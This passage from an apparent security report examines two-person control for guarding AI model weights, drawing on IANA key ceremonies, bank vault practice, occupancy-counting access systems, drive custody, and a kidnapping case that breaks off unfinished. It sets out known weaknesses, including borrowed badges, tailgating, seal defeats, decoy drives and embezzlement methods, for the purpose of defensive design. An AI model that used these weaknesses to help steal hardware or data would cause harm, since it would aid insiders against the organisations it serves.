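IANA requires a quorum of three for routine signing and five for recovery, which should seldom be necessary. According to its *Key Ceremony Roles*, IANA tries to have at least four crypto officers at every ceremony, in case one cannot complete the task. The holders of recovery shares must prove once a year that they still have them, because if three shares were lost, the remaining four would not be enough to rebuild the backup key.

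The right-hand column is too optimistic when one event affects everyone, as travel restrictions did in 2020. IANA already had a plan for operating without the minimum number of outside officers, but it had not clearly defined when it could use that plan. An organization that sets a high quorum needs a similar fallback, which a dishonest insider may find easier to exploit than the quorum.

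## How do banks divide control of a vault?

A bank branch opens its vault every working morning, often with a few employees present and customers already waiting, whereas IANA needs its root key only about four times a year and can script every step. The vault's locks can require two people, but much of the protection depends on routines that busy staff repeat hundreds of times a year.

### Locks that need two people

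Some vault doors have two key locks, each with a different keyholder. Capital City Bank's *Vault Access* (2024), the US bank's staff instructions, also covers doors with one key lock and one combination lock. One employee may have only the key, and another may have only the combination. If the door has just a combination lock, the bank splits the combination into two parts.

Splitting a combination between two employees needs no extra hardware, but as with any code cut into parts, knowing one part makes the rest easier to guess. If the combination is three numbers from 0 to 99 and each try takes 30 seconds, an employee who knows the first two numbers could find the third in at most 50 minutes, while a colleague who knows only the third would need up to 83 hours to find the others. Either employee can also learn the rest by watching the other enter it, so each has to stand back while the other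 dials.

Some electronic locks open only after two people enter different codes within a short time. Each code is complete in itself, so knowing one does not make the other easier to guess. A manager can delete one employee's code without changing anyone else's, and many models record which codes opened the door and when. However, the lock does not verify who enters each code, so an employee who has learned a colleague's code can enter both, and the record will look as if two people opened the door.

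### Locks that make everyone wait

A time lock is a clock mechanism inside the vault door that blocks the bolts until a set number of hours has passed. Until then, even people who have every key and combination cannot open the door. The American lockmaker James Sargent made the first commercially successful time locks in the 1870s, when gangs were seizing cashiers at home and forcing them to open their banks at night. Time locks gave gangs much less reason to do this, because the cashier could not open the vault before morning.

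The time lock also stops dishonest employees from opening the vault at midnight, even if they have the whole combination between them. It gives no protection once the set hour has passed. A mistake in setting it can lock the staff out the next day, so Capital City Bank requires two employees to set the timer together, and only once they are ready to close the door.

During business hours, a time-delay lock makes anyone who enters a valid code wait several minutes. It then allows a short window for opening, usually after the person enters the code again. If nobody opens the door in time, the wait starts over. The delay gives police time to arrive during a robbery, and many robbers will not want to stay that long. It protects much less against an employee with an ordinary reason to visit the vault, although a countdown at an odd hour might make a colleague ask questions.

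An AI company could put a time lock on a room of backup drives that staff visit once a week. The same lock would be impractical on a room of running servers, because technicians have to reach machines that fail at night.

### Law and custom

The *Bank Protection Act* (U.S. Code, 1968) required federal regulators to set minimum standards for security devices and procedures that would discourage robbery, burglary and larceny at a reasonable cost. The Federal Reserve (1969) then set standards for the banks it supervised. New vault doors should be at least three and a half inches thick, with a combination lock, a time lock and a lockable inner gate for daytime use. A bank could choose weaker equipment if it recorded its reasons and sent them to its regional Reserve Bank. The regulation required banks to report larcenies only when the thief was not an employee, which suggests that outsiders were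 the main concern.

The current regulation for banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is less specific. *Minimum Security Procedures* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) requires a vault, safe or other secure space; an alarm; tamper-resistant locks on outside doors; and procedures for opening, closing and safekeeping. It does not mention time locks or dual control.

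Dual control appears instead in the manuals that bank examiners use. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018) tells examiners to check whether a bank requires dual control for opening and closing the vault and for safeguarding duplicate keys and combinations. The Comptroller's Handbook's *Internal Control Questionnaires and Verification Procedures* (2007), written for examiners of national banks, also asks whether the people who open and close the vault sign a register and whether a second officer checks the time lock's setting. In both manuals, "dual control" also covers tasks that two employees do together, such as counting a shipment of cash.

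Examiners use the more detailed procedures mainly at banks where they already have concerns. The security regulation does not expressly forbid one person from opening a vault, but an examiner can treat the practice as a weakness and press the bank to change it. Custom probably matters more than law here. According to an undated article on the trade site BankersOnline, there are more than 54,000 US bank offices, and almost all of them need two people to open the vault.

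### A day at the vault

At Capital City Bank, two authorized employees open the main door in the morning. They disarm the vault alarm, enter the date and time in a log, and both sign it. The inner gate stays locked, because the main door may be open for hours. Staff who need regular access can have their own key to the gate.

The bank's other instructions distinguish vaults under the "single control" of a lead teller from those under dual control. So even when two people are at the door in the morning, one person may have sole control of the cash later in the day. Putting one person in charge of cash helps identify who is responsible for a shortage. For the same reason, the FDIC manual tells examiners to check that each teller has sole access to their own drawer. But a lead teller who controls both the vault and its records can hide a shortage for a long time.

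A two-person count is useful only if both people count. Each should open the bundles, count the notes and coins, and compare the total with the records before signing. The FDIC manual also calls for surprise counts of vault cash that include every strapped packet.

When examiners count the cash themselves, the Comptroller's Handbook tells them to stop uncontrolled movements in or out of the vault and seal its compartments until they finish. The bank's custodian and the examiner both stay with the cash during the count. Without these controls, an employee could use the same money to cover shortages in two places. The manager of a Citizens Bank branch in Tewksbury, Massachusetts, similarly used money from deposits and shipments to replace cash he had taken, according to *Lawrence Man Sentenced to Prison for Bank Embezzlement* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts.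 He took $374,233, mainly from two cash machines, and falsified the branch's balance sheets.

To refill a cash machine, two employees take money from the vault and record the amount, then open the machine and count what is left. If the machine held $40,000 after the last refill and has since paid out $31,000, it should now hold $9,000. They investigate any difference, load the new cash and sign for it. The NCUA's *Cash*, a guide for examiners of US credit unions, tells them to check whether two people open, count, refill and balance the machines. The Comptroller's Handbook includes a question on whether a bank employee attends all maintenance, even when the machine is empty.

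Visits to fill the cash machine give a thief an excuse to carry a lot of cash. In July 2021 the assistant manager of a bank in Wellston, Missouri, pretended to fill the machine, hid $284,000 in a box and took it to her car. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Ex-employee sentenced for stealing $284,000 from St. Louis County bank* (2022), she shared the money with a teller and a security guard after work. Requiring a second person to accompany her would not have helped if that person had been either of those colleagues.

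Capital City Bank's *Vault Transfer Reference Guide* requires a count under dual control, recorded on a balance sheet, when a new custodian takes over the vault. The count establishes what the new custodian has received, so that nobody can later blame them for an earlier shortage. If an acting custodian takes over under dual control, the bank requires that person and a second employee to sign for transactions.

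At closing time, two employees set the time lock, close the door and spin the dial to clear the combination. Both sign the log, which also records how many hours they set on the timer.

When an employee leaves, the bank needs to ensure that any combination or key that person had no longer works. The Comptroller's Handbook asks whether banks change combinations periodically and whenever a custodian changes. With a split combination, the new holder should choose and enter the replacement numbers out of the other holder's sight. If the remaining employee changes the whole combination alone, that employee will know both parts. Someone who returns a key may have copied it, so the only sure remedy is to change the lock.

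### How dual control lapses

BankersOnline describes a Monday morning when a branch is short a teller, customers are lined up outside, and 27 bags of overnight deposits need opening. Two employees are supposed to open and count every bag together. Under that pressure, letting one person do it can seem reasonable, and usually nothing bad happens.

A bank in Houston split its vault combination between a teller, Christopher Merhan, and his supervisor. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Christopher Merhan* (1999), Merhan was supposed to know only the first two of three numbers, and his supervisor knew the last. The supervisor was sometimes late for work and gave Merhan the third number so that he could open the vault alone. Their superiors did not know that the number had been shared.

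In May 1997 Merhan told police that armed robbers had forced him to open the vault, from which they took about $392,000. He said he told them he did not have the full combination, but they already knew that he did. Accomplices later testified that the robbery was staged and that Merhan had supplied the alarm codes and a drawing of the branch. Telephone records also helped expose his part in the plan. A jury convicted him of conspiracy but acquitted him of bank larceny. His role would have been harder to carry out if the supervisor had kept the last number of the split combination secret.

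A badly protected backup of the combination can let one person open a vault that is meant to require two. At a Washington branch of Riggs National Bank in 1977, the head teller had memorized the combination to the cash reserve vault, and only officers held keys. The bank kept a copy of the combination in a stapled envelope in the manager's vault, in case the head teller was away. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Anita G. Whitlock* (1980) recounts how Whitlock, an officer with a key, opened the envelope and put the staples back close to their original positions. She went into the vault alone three or four times before she took $85,000.

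A week later, the head teller noticed that bundles of cash seemed to be missing, and an audit confirmed the loss. Investigators then found unusual transactions in the personal accounts of three officers, including Whitlock, who confessed. A numbered tamper-evident bag, like those that IANA uses for its smartcards, would have made it harder to hide that the envelope had been opened. Someone would still have had to inspect the bag regularly, because nobody noticed the staples before the theft.

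Sometimes two people enter the vault, but only one checks the cash. *Yes, Banks Have Tangible Inventory* (Gordon, 2016) describes a head teller who took about $400,000 over several years. Another teller went with her to count the cash but only compared the amounts she reported with a printed spreadsheet. To hide the missing notes, the head teller overstated the amount of coin. At one point the records showed more than $220,000 in quarters, which would have weighed over five tons. An internal auditor also counted the notes but did not compare the results with the daily records. A full count of the vault revealed the shortage.

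At another bank, Gordon reports, a head teller stole nearly $2 million over 17 years. The bank's policy required two people to enter the vault, but she often went in alone. During counts, she read out the amounts on the tags of large cash bags and a colleague wrote them down. An audit of the bank's profitability found that the bank appeared to be keeping too much cash, so managers arranged a full count. The head teller did not come to work that day, and the bags contained only other empty bags. In Nebraska Banker (2016), Gordon recommends opening every bag and having people who do not normally use the vault make unannounced counts.

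A bank may also drop dual control for a good reason and then fail to restore it in time. The COVID-19 pandemic reduced staffing at a branch in Venice, Florida, and left one employee with sole access to its vault. She began stealing cash in 2020, according to *Former Banker Pleads Guilty To Embezzlement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, 2025). She hid the shortage with sham withdrawals and deposits in a customer's account, and was still filing false reports about them in June 2023.

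Signatures are an especially weak substitute for a second person because they can be forged. Westfair Online reported that prosecutors accused a banker in Mamaroneck, New York, of taking more than $1 million in 2024. He allegedly prepared an accurate cash report for his supervisor to approve, then sent headquarters an inflated version with a forged signature. An FBI agent's affidavit describes a video of him practicing the signature. The report predates any trial.

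Banks must lock employees in sensitive positions out of their electronic systems for several days each year, and this rule led to the discovery. The banker asked for an exception, but the bank refused. While he was away, a teller reconciling the cash found a discrepancy. The banker's last report had put $1,145,050 in the vault, but officials found little more than $100,000. Compulsory leave would also be useful at an AI company, where a substitute might discover an unrecorded drive or a camera that someone had turned away.

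## How do doors and access systems enforce a two-person rule?

A vault lock that needs two keyholders can't stop one of them from leaving the other alone with the cash once the door is open. To apply a two-person rule for as long as anyone is inside, a site has to keep count of the people in the room. Many electronic access control systems, which read badges and release door locks, offer this as optional software. *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), the US Defense Department's design criteria for its own buildings, sets out how the feature should behave.

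An AI company may already own much of the equipment for a two-person rule. The research organization RAND includes badge and biometric systems, guards, cameras and access logs among its baseline controls for sites that run AI systems. None of these requires a second person in the room, so the company would still need software that counts people and responds when only one is left.

### Counting to two

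A two-person rule allows a room to be empty or to hold two or more people, but forbids one person from being in it alone.

| People inside | Event | Response | People inside afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One person presents a valid card | Keep the door locked and wait for a second card | 0 |
| 0 | Two people present valid cards within the time window | Unlock the door | 2 |
| 2 | A third person presents a valid card | Unlock the door | 3 |
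| 3 | One person leaves | Record the exit | 2 |
| 2 | One person leaves | Start a timer, then sound an alarm if one person is still alone | 1, then 0 or 2 |
| Any | Someone opens an emergency exit | Sound an alarm and let everyone out | Unknown until guards check |

The system might require the second person to present a card within 15 seconds of the first. Without a time limit, one person could present a card and leave, and a colleague could present another an hour later and enter alone.

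Presenting two cards in quick succession does not guarantee that two people enter the room, because one of them may turn back at the door. PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Card Production and Provisioning* (2016), a standard for companies that make payment cards, therefore requires the system to change its record only after a person has passed all the way through. The council last updated the standard in June 2022, according to its *Request for Comments*, so some details may have changed.

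Once two people are inside, DoD lets others come and go individually as long as at least two remain. The last two must badge out one right after the other. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security v3.1* has a similar rule for rooms where staff load cryptographic keys into payment equipment. If only one person would remain, everyone must leave until at least two can be inside. So if one of two technicians needs a break, both must leave unless a third person comes in first.

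When two people leave one after the other, the second is briefly alone, so the system needs a grace period. In card factories, the PCI Security Standards Council requires an alarm when fewer than two authorized employees are present for more than a minute. Someone alone in a server room for a minute would have far too little time to copy a large model, but could pocket a drive.

### Readers on both sides

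The count of people in the room is correct only if the system records departures as well as arrivals. Suppose three technicians badge in through a door with a reader only on the outside, and two of them later leave. The count is still three, so no alarm sounds when the third is left alone.

A reader on the inside solves this only if everyone uses it. If two of the three leave on one badge, the system still counts two people inside and doesn't detect that the remaining person is alone. If someone slips in behind a pair, the system counts two people when there are three, so an alarm sounds when one leaves, even though two remain.

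Anti-passback is the usual way to make people badge out. This software rule rejects a card at the entrance if it was already used to enter and hasn't since been used to leave. It was originally meant to stop people from passing a card back to a friend outside. DoD also describes a looser version that blocks a second entry for a set period, such as half an hour. This version needs no exit reader, but it doesn't record departures, so it can't be used to count the people inside.

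Strict anti-passback is unpopular because anyone who forgets to badge out cannot get back in. An expert quoted in Security Magazine suggests leaving the card active, notifying the person's supervisor and requiring both to take security classes. That might suit an office, but in a room with a two-person rule, a forgotten exit would leave the occupant count one too high until somebody corrected it.

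Anti-passback also doesn't stop someone from borrowing a card while its owner is elsewhere. A lone employee with two cards can present both within the time window, and the system will count two people inside. The electronic vault locks that accept two codes from the same bank employee have the same weakness.

### Letting people through one at a time

DoD uses "piggybacking" for following someone through a door with that person's knowledge, and "tailgating" for doing it without that person's knowledge. An interlocking vestibule, or mantrap, is a small booth with a door at each end, and it can prevent both. A person opens the outer door with a card, steps inside and waits for it to close. The inner door then requires a PIN or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and stays shut if the outer door is open or a sensor detects a second person. A guard can watch by video and override the inner door.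 Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard would require vestibules at AI companies too.

A biometric enforces a two-person rule better than a card and PIN, because an employee can lend both of those to a colleague. Full-height turnstiles, like the one in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Reactor Access Zones*, turn only far enough to admit one person, but without a biometric, someone could still get through with a borrowed card.

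A one-person vestibule requires the pair to enter separately, so the first person is alone inside the secured area until the second gets through. If each passage takes 20 seconds, that wait fits within the one-minute limit for card factories. A two-person vestibule would avoid the wait, but its sensors would have to distinguish two people from three.

Any other way into the room also undermines the count. The PCI Security Standards Council requires walls and ceilings that prevent entry through false ceilings or raised floors, and raised floors are common in data centers. DoD warns about magnetic locks that a motion sensor releases from the inside. Someone inside can trigger the sensor by walking past it, and an accomplice outside can open the door when they hear the lock click.

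### Checking the count against the room

Motion detectors provide an independent check on the count of people inside. The PCI Security Standards Council requires an alarm if anything moves in a card factory's secure area when the count is zero. This would catch an intruder who slipped in behind a pair and stayed after they left. But an ordinary motion detector can't tell one person from two, so it wouldn't reveal that someone was alone when the count was two. Cameras with people-counting software could help, although tall server racks block much of their view.

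Each enclosed space needs its own count, because two people in adjoining rooms cannot watch each other. PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Card Production Logical Security Requirements Technical FAQs for v1.1* (2016) explains which spaces are separate rooms. A glass-walled office is a separate room, because glass restricts access even though people can see through it. An area behind an opaque curtain is also a room, but one behind clear plastic flaps is not. The FAQs forbid enclosed toilets unless local law requires them. A company with a side room that does not comply can close it off, merge it with a larger room or remove the door. By the same reasoning, an enclosed aisle between server racks, with a door at each end, would need a separate count.

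Little public test data exists on how often these systems miscount people. Researchers at US nuclear sites tried out several in the late 1980s. A system described in *Demonstration Personnel and Material Tracking System ANL-W* (1988) had a sensor on either side of each badge reader to detect people entering the doorway. *Item and personnel tracking*, a conference paper from the same period, judged the technology effective and economical but called for more accurate tracking of people.

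Johnson Engineering Corporation developed a tracking system under contract to Sandia National Laboratories. It used a badge on a fiber-optic neckband, and the badge sent an alarm if anyone cut or unfastened the band. Trujillo's *Addressing the Insider Threat Through the Use of a Real Time Personnel and Material Tracking System* reports that Sandia installed the system at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in March 1988 and tested it for about six weeks. Some equipment had problems, but the system "functioned as designed" after they were fixed. Trujillo does not say how often it miscounted people or raised false alarms.

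An improved version could also enforce the rule at individual workbenches. Trujillo and Hoover's *Demonstration of a Real Time Personnel and Material Tracking System* describes antennas on both sides of each door, which showed the direction of travel, and others above the benches. Some workers could be alone at a bench for a limited time before an alarm sounded, while others set it off as soon as they approached. Moving material from a bench required two authorized people there. This was a demonstration in a mock-up of a weapons plant, and again the paper gives no error rates.

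Even a low error rate could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a door miscounts one passage in 1,000 and people pass through it 200 times a day. That makes

200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days.

Each error stays in the count until someone corrects it. Staff who often have to reset the system after false alarms may stop investigating them. Anyone who can reset the count can also hide a lone visit.

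### Choosing who can pair up

Access software can also restrict who may enter with whom. The 2006 edition of the Pentagon's criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF*, notes that most systems can require a specific second person. With role pairing, the system requires one person from each of two lists, such as hardware technicians and security staff. Two friends on the same team therefore can't enter as a pair, and a dishonest technician has to recruit someone from another department.

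The system then has to count each role separately. Suppose one technician and two security officers are inside. If the technician leaves, two authorized people remain, but they are not the required combination. Software that checks roles only on entry would miss this. The software also has to avoid counting someone who is on both lists as a complete pair.

A related feature handles visitors. DoD describes an escort setting that stops a visitor's card from working unless an authorized escort accompanies the visitor.

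### Getting out in a fire

For fire safety, a door must let one person leave without the other, even though keeping it locked until both were ready would be the simplest way to prevent someone from being left alone. One person may need to escape while the other is unconscious or at the other end of the room. DoD says badging out must be "procedural only" and people must be able to leave freely at all times.

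The 2006 edition described the two-person feature as making it "impossible" for someone to be alone in the area, whereas the 2025 edition refers to "mitigating" insider threats. The newer wording is more realistic because a door that anyone can open from the inside cannot stop one person from leaving another alone in the area. The system can only detect the violation and alert guards.

Designers can still keep people from getting in through the exits. An electric lock can stay locked from the outside during a power failure while the inside handle still works. The PCI Security Standards Council requires card factories to fit emergency exits with audible alarms and monitor them around the clock. An emergency exit from the vault must also be impossible to open from the outside.

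An evacuation makes the count unreliable, since few people will stop to badge out. A thief could set off the fire alarm and stay behind. After an evacuation, guards should search the room in pairs and reset the count to zero before anyone returns to work. During the emergency, an up-to-date count also helps rescuers see who may still be inside.

Rescuers and repair crews may also need to get in quickly. NRC's *Issue 81* describes how the US nuclear regulator changed its rules to require access systems at power plants to allow for rapid entry as well as exit. A data center could let firefighters in without a matched pair of badges, as long as guards accompanied them when it was safe and checked the equipment afterwards.

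### Locks on the racks

Server racks can stay locked in an emergency because, unlike rooms, they have no people inside who need to get out. Some electronic rack locks release only after two people present credentials within a short time of each other. A company could also connect the rack locks to the room's occupancy count so that no rack would unlock with fewer than two people in the room. Technicians could then do routine work elsewhere in the room without getting access to every server.

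The lock needs to verify people as well as cards. The PCI Security Standards Council requires vault doors to have a mechanism that one person cannot operate with someone else's credentials. A rack lock could meet the same requirement by checking two people's fingerprints. The lock also needs a sensor that sounds an alarm if the rack stays open too long, because the second person can leave as soon as it opens. Staff also have to keep the racks locked, and Pentagon inspectors found that staff at National Security Agency sites had not always done so.

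### What the log leaves out

A good system can establish that two particular people were in a room from 2:10 to 2:50 and opened one rack. Its log can't show whether the second person watched what the first was doing. Antennas like those above the benches in the mock-up could show that both were standing at the rack, but not which way either was facing.

Role pairing can ensure that the second person is on a list of qualified technicians, but that person may not understand the particular repair or recognize the wrong cable.

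Biometric checks cannot detect coercion, because a fingerprint matches equally well when its owner is under threat. Some keypads accept a duress code that opens the door and silently alerts guards, but a frightened employee has to remember the code and be willing to risk using it.

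## How are moving drives and hardware kept under two-person custody?

The controls on a server room protect a drive only while it stays inside, and failed drives have to be removed. If an AI company had 10,000 drives that may hold weights and 1 percent of them failed each year, for example, it would have to remove, store and destroy 100 drives a year, or about two a week. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, when and in what condition. Under two-person custody, two people check the item at each step and both sign the record.

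A failed drive can still contain readable data, because a fault in its electronics may leave the memory chips or magnetic disks intact. The current US guidance on erasing storage is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST finalized in September 2025. In the public draft from that July, they warned that overwriting does not work on damaged media and that destruction may be the only option. An AI company could build a two-person procedure for failed drives from existing practices for storage media, cryptographic keys and classified papers.

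### Removing and sealing the drive

The work order should name the server, the slot and the drive's serial number. One technician removes the drive. The second reads the serial number from the drive and checks it against the inventory, and both sign the custody record. Without this check, a thief could hand in a dead drive of the same model and keep the real one. A thief could also switch the labels, so the second technician should compare the number with the one the server recorded electronically before the drive failed.

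The two people also need to agree on which of a drive's serial numbers to record. In 2017 Morgan Stanley's brokerage business hired a contractor to dispose of 61 servers containing 244 drives. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), the serial numbers on the destruction certificate did not match the firm's records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the firm and the contractor had recorded different ones. The drives had been destroyed and could not be checked, so the firm had to trace the numbers through the manufacturers.

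Next, the pair put the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag. The second person checks the bag for damage and records its number to tie the drive to that bag, and both sign across the seal. The easiest time to switch drives is just before the bag closes, so the second person should keep the drive in sight from the slot to the bag.

An intact seal is weaker evidence against tampering than it looks. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of security seal, some commercial and some developed by the US government. They found quick, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat all 94, and the more expensive seals were not reliably more secure. They concluded that minor changes to the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve many of them. Because the researchers were specialists trying to beat the seals, the study does not measure how often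 an ordinary thief would succeed or an inspector would notice. Many seals sold today are also newer than the ones tested. The findings are still a good reason to keep a sealed drive behind a lock, and to photograph the seal so that inspectors can compare more than its number.

### Storage and the journey

The sealed drive goes into a cabinet with two locks. Both keyholders check the bag number against the custody record and sign whenever the drive goes in or comes out. If one person could open the cabinet alone, a weekend would be more than enough time to copy the drive if it still worked. As with the Air Force's seals, neither keyholder should control the stock of blank bags. Neither should be able to edit the custody record either, because they could then change the bag number on file.

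A deadline limits how long a drive is exposed. Morgan Stanley's policy let an approved vendor hold backup tapes for no more than 24 hours before destroying them. According to the SEC, the firm did not follow its rules for any of the roughly 40,000 tapes that one contractor handled.

If the company destroys drives in the same building, it does not need a courier. Otherwise it could borrow from the US rules for classified material, which require two layers of wrapping that conceal the contents and show signs of tampering. The inner layer is marked with the classification, and nothing on the outer layer reveals that the contents are classified. Two cleared people normally carry Top Secret cryptographic keys together.

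For a drive, the second courier would check the seal at collection and stay with the package throughout the trip. The sender would record the serial number, seal number, couriers and departure time, and send a copy to the destination separately, because couriers carrying the only copy could swap the drive and alter the record to match. At the destination, two people who did not travel with the drive would check it against the separate copy and return a signed receipt. An unexplained extra hour on the road should count as a possible theft even if the seal is intact.

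### Destruction before a witness

NIST's guidance describes three ways to sanitize storage, which means making its data unrecoverable with a given amount of effort. Clearing protects against simple recovery methods, usually by overwriting the data. Purging protects against advanced laboratory methods and may leave the device usable. Destruction gives the same protection as purging, but the device can no longer store data.

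Cloud companies commonly shred old drives, but shredding may not be enough for model weights. In the July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard advised against shredding or pulverizing media for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives use harder materials and store data more densely. They listed incineration and melting among the alternatives. According to NIST's announcement, the final version mostly leaves technical details to other standards, including those of the National Security Agency.

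Just before destruction, the witness and the operator open the bag together, and the witness checks the serial number again. The witness then watches the drive go into the machine and inspects what comes out. If the witness looks away after the check and before the drive goes in, the operator can feed in a decoy and get a genuine certificate of destruction for a drive that still exists. Destroying drives in batches makes this easier because nobody can count the drives from the fragments.

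The certificate in the July draft includes the drive's make, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of whoever verified the result. For two-person destruction, the operator and witness would both sign. They need to check both that the machine finished and that the method was good enough, because a shredder can run without errors and still leave pieces that are too large.

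Certificates cover only the drives that reached the machine. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that they cannot show that an organization is sanitizing everything it brought in. Somebody has to compare the certificates with the full inventory, or a drive that disappeared from a cabinet may go unnoticed.

Google said in 2024 that it tracks storage equipment with barcodes and asset tags from purchase to destruction. If staff could not erase a drive, they stored it securely until they could crush or shred it. Another Google account from that year said that a retired encrypted drive could leave the company's custody intact only after it had been erased and had passed two independent verifications, and that Google shredded on site any drives that failed. The two verifications do not necessarily involve two people watching the same drive.

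Pescitelli (2025) announced in *The future of media sanitization at Google* that from November 2025 Google would start to replace overwriting with cryptographic erasure, which means deleting the keys to encrypted data. Google had been destroying many drives each year because they failed verification after overwriting, and it now expects to reuse more of them. However, security with the new method depends on deleting every copy of the keys.

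### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

In 2016 Morgan Stanley's brokerage business emptied two data centers. It hired a moving company that had no experience destroying data and was supposed to have a specialist firm wipe the devices. Early in the project the movers stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped devices to another company. The SEC found that the movers sold about 4,900 pieces of equipment. Many could not store data, but the equipment included arrays with about 1,000 hard drives.

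The buyer issued certificates confirming only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The movers forwarded them to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and nobody there reviewed them. Morgan Stanley also paid the movers for wiping that never happened.

In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought some of the drives through an online auction and could read the firm's data. In 2021 the firm obtained another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in 2022. The only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes had been destroyed was an email the buyer sent about 18 months after supposedly having them burned.

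Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The trade publication E-Scrap News put the total cost of Morgan Stanley's disposal failures at more than $163 million, including a $60 million Treasury Department fine and a $68.2 million settlement.

The firm needed someone to check the certificates against its inventory. A second person at the loading dock would probably not have prevented these losses, because the movers had permission to take the equipment.

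It also ignored a precaution about transport. The arrays spread data across several drives, and reading it required most of those drives in the right order, so Morgan Stanley's policy advised against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The movers left them together in their shelves. An AI company could send drives from an array separately, so that someone who stole one shipment would get only part of a model. This would not help if a single drive held a complete copy.

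### Returning a failed accelerator

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how AI accelerators keep model parameters in fast memory while they work. That memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But the circuit board may have other memory that keeps data without power, and a company that returns a whole server might leave a storage drive inside.

Before hardware is returned, the second person should confirm that the power is off and check the serial number against the work order. The pair then compare the hardware with the maker's list of components that retain data, and remove or erase each one. Both sign a record of what they removed and seal the package. If nobody inspects the package before it is sealed, a thief could hide a drive in it and have an accomplice collect the drive at the other end.

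In their July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard treated equipment as outside an organization's control if it was sent back under warranty and the organization would not get it back. Equipment sent for repair could still count as under control if the contract protected the confidentiality of its data. An AI company should therefore finish erasing an accelerator before shipping it for exchange, or destroy it and give up the warranty replacement.

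Future accelerators may be harder to return because Thiergart and colleagues want each one to store cryptographic keys and have a permanent identity that other machines can verify. Before returning one, staff would have to erase its keys and remove its identity from the list of trusted machines. The draft standard also requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use, so a replacement needs checking when it arrives.

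### Carrying weights between sites

Couriers may become more important if AI companies restrict their networks. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in isolated systems called Weight Enclaves, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If a company wanted the theft of a 2-terabyte model over the network to take a year, the limit would be

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

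A legitimate copy would also take a year at that speed, so the draft requires any transfer above the limit to go on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which it does not specify. An enclave must be in a single facility and cannot have a direct network connection to another, so a company running its best model at three sites would probably need couriers for every new version.

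Training one model at several sites could require far more trips. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites exchange training updates once a day on physical media. Two sites sending each other a drive daily would make 730 deliveries a year, and three sites would make 2,190 if each sent drives to the other two. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this restriction.

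A limit that makes network theft harder could therefore give thieves more chances to steal a drive. These drives would also be more attractive than failed ones, because they work and may hold a complete model.

### Encryption with the keys held elsewhere

To protect a drive in transit, the sending site can encrypt the weights with a new key for each trip and keep the key in a hardware security module. Two people at the destination confirm the serial number and seal, and two others then authorize sending the key by a separate route. If the drive never arrives, the sender deletes the key so that anyone who stole the drive has only unreadable data. The couriers cannot read the weights even if they collude, unless someone with access to the key helps them.

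A courier could still copy the encrypted data and obtain the key later. The company should therefore destroy all copies of the key, including backups, once the destination has stored the weights encrypted with a new key. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advised against trusting cryptographic erasure when backup keys exist elsewhere, unless the organization is highly confident about how it stored and managed them.

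Deleting an encryption key does not protect data that the drive stored before encryption began. Morgan Stanley could not find 42 devices from its branch offices, all of which might have held unencrypted customer data. According to the SEC, the devices could encrypt data, but the firm did not turn the feature on until 2018. Even then, because of a manufacturer's flaw, the feature protected only new or overwritten data.

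The weights are also exposed at both ends of the trip. An insider at the sending site could copy them before encryption or prepare a second drive with their own key, and an insider at the destination could copy them after decryption. Two-person control is therefore necessary where staff load and unload the drives, however strong the encryption is.

Someone could also replace the drive with one that holds altered weights. To detect this, the sending site can digitally sign the weights, and the destination can check the signature before loading the model.

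## What happens when attackers coerce both keyholders?

Two-person custody works only if at least one of the two people is free to refuse. In a tiger kidnapping, a gang captures a bank official and holds their family hostage to force them to fetch large sums from the bank, according to The Irish Times' *Ahern concerned at tiger raids*. The name comes from the way the gang stalks its target. The official arrives at work with a genuine pass and the right key, so the locks and badge readers don't detect the coercion.

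### The Northern Bank robbery

In 2004 Northern Bank kept much of its cash in vaults at its Belfast headquarters. Each shift had two keyholders, one managerial and one supervisory. On Monday 20 December the keyholders were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and Chris Ward, a junior colleague.

On the Sunday evening, men dressed as police officers came to McMullan's isolated country house and told him that a relative had been in an accident. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied up him and his wife, and drove her away. Other gang members held Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend at Ward's home in west Belfast. They drove Ward to McMullan's house and told both men what to do the next day. This account comes from the prosecution's opening speech at a later trial, as reported in the Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*.

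McMullan testified that the gang repeatedly threatened to kill his wife if anything went wrong, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*. The gang knew he had attended a lecture about kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget what he had learned.

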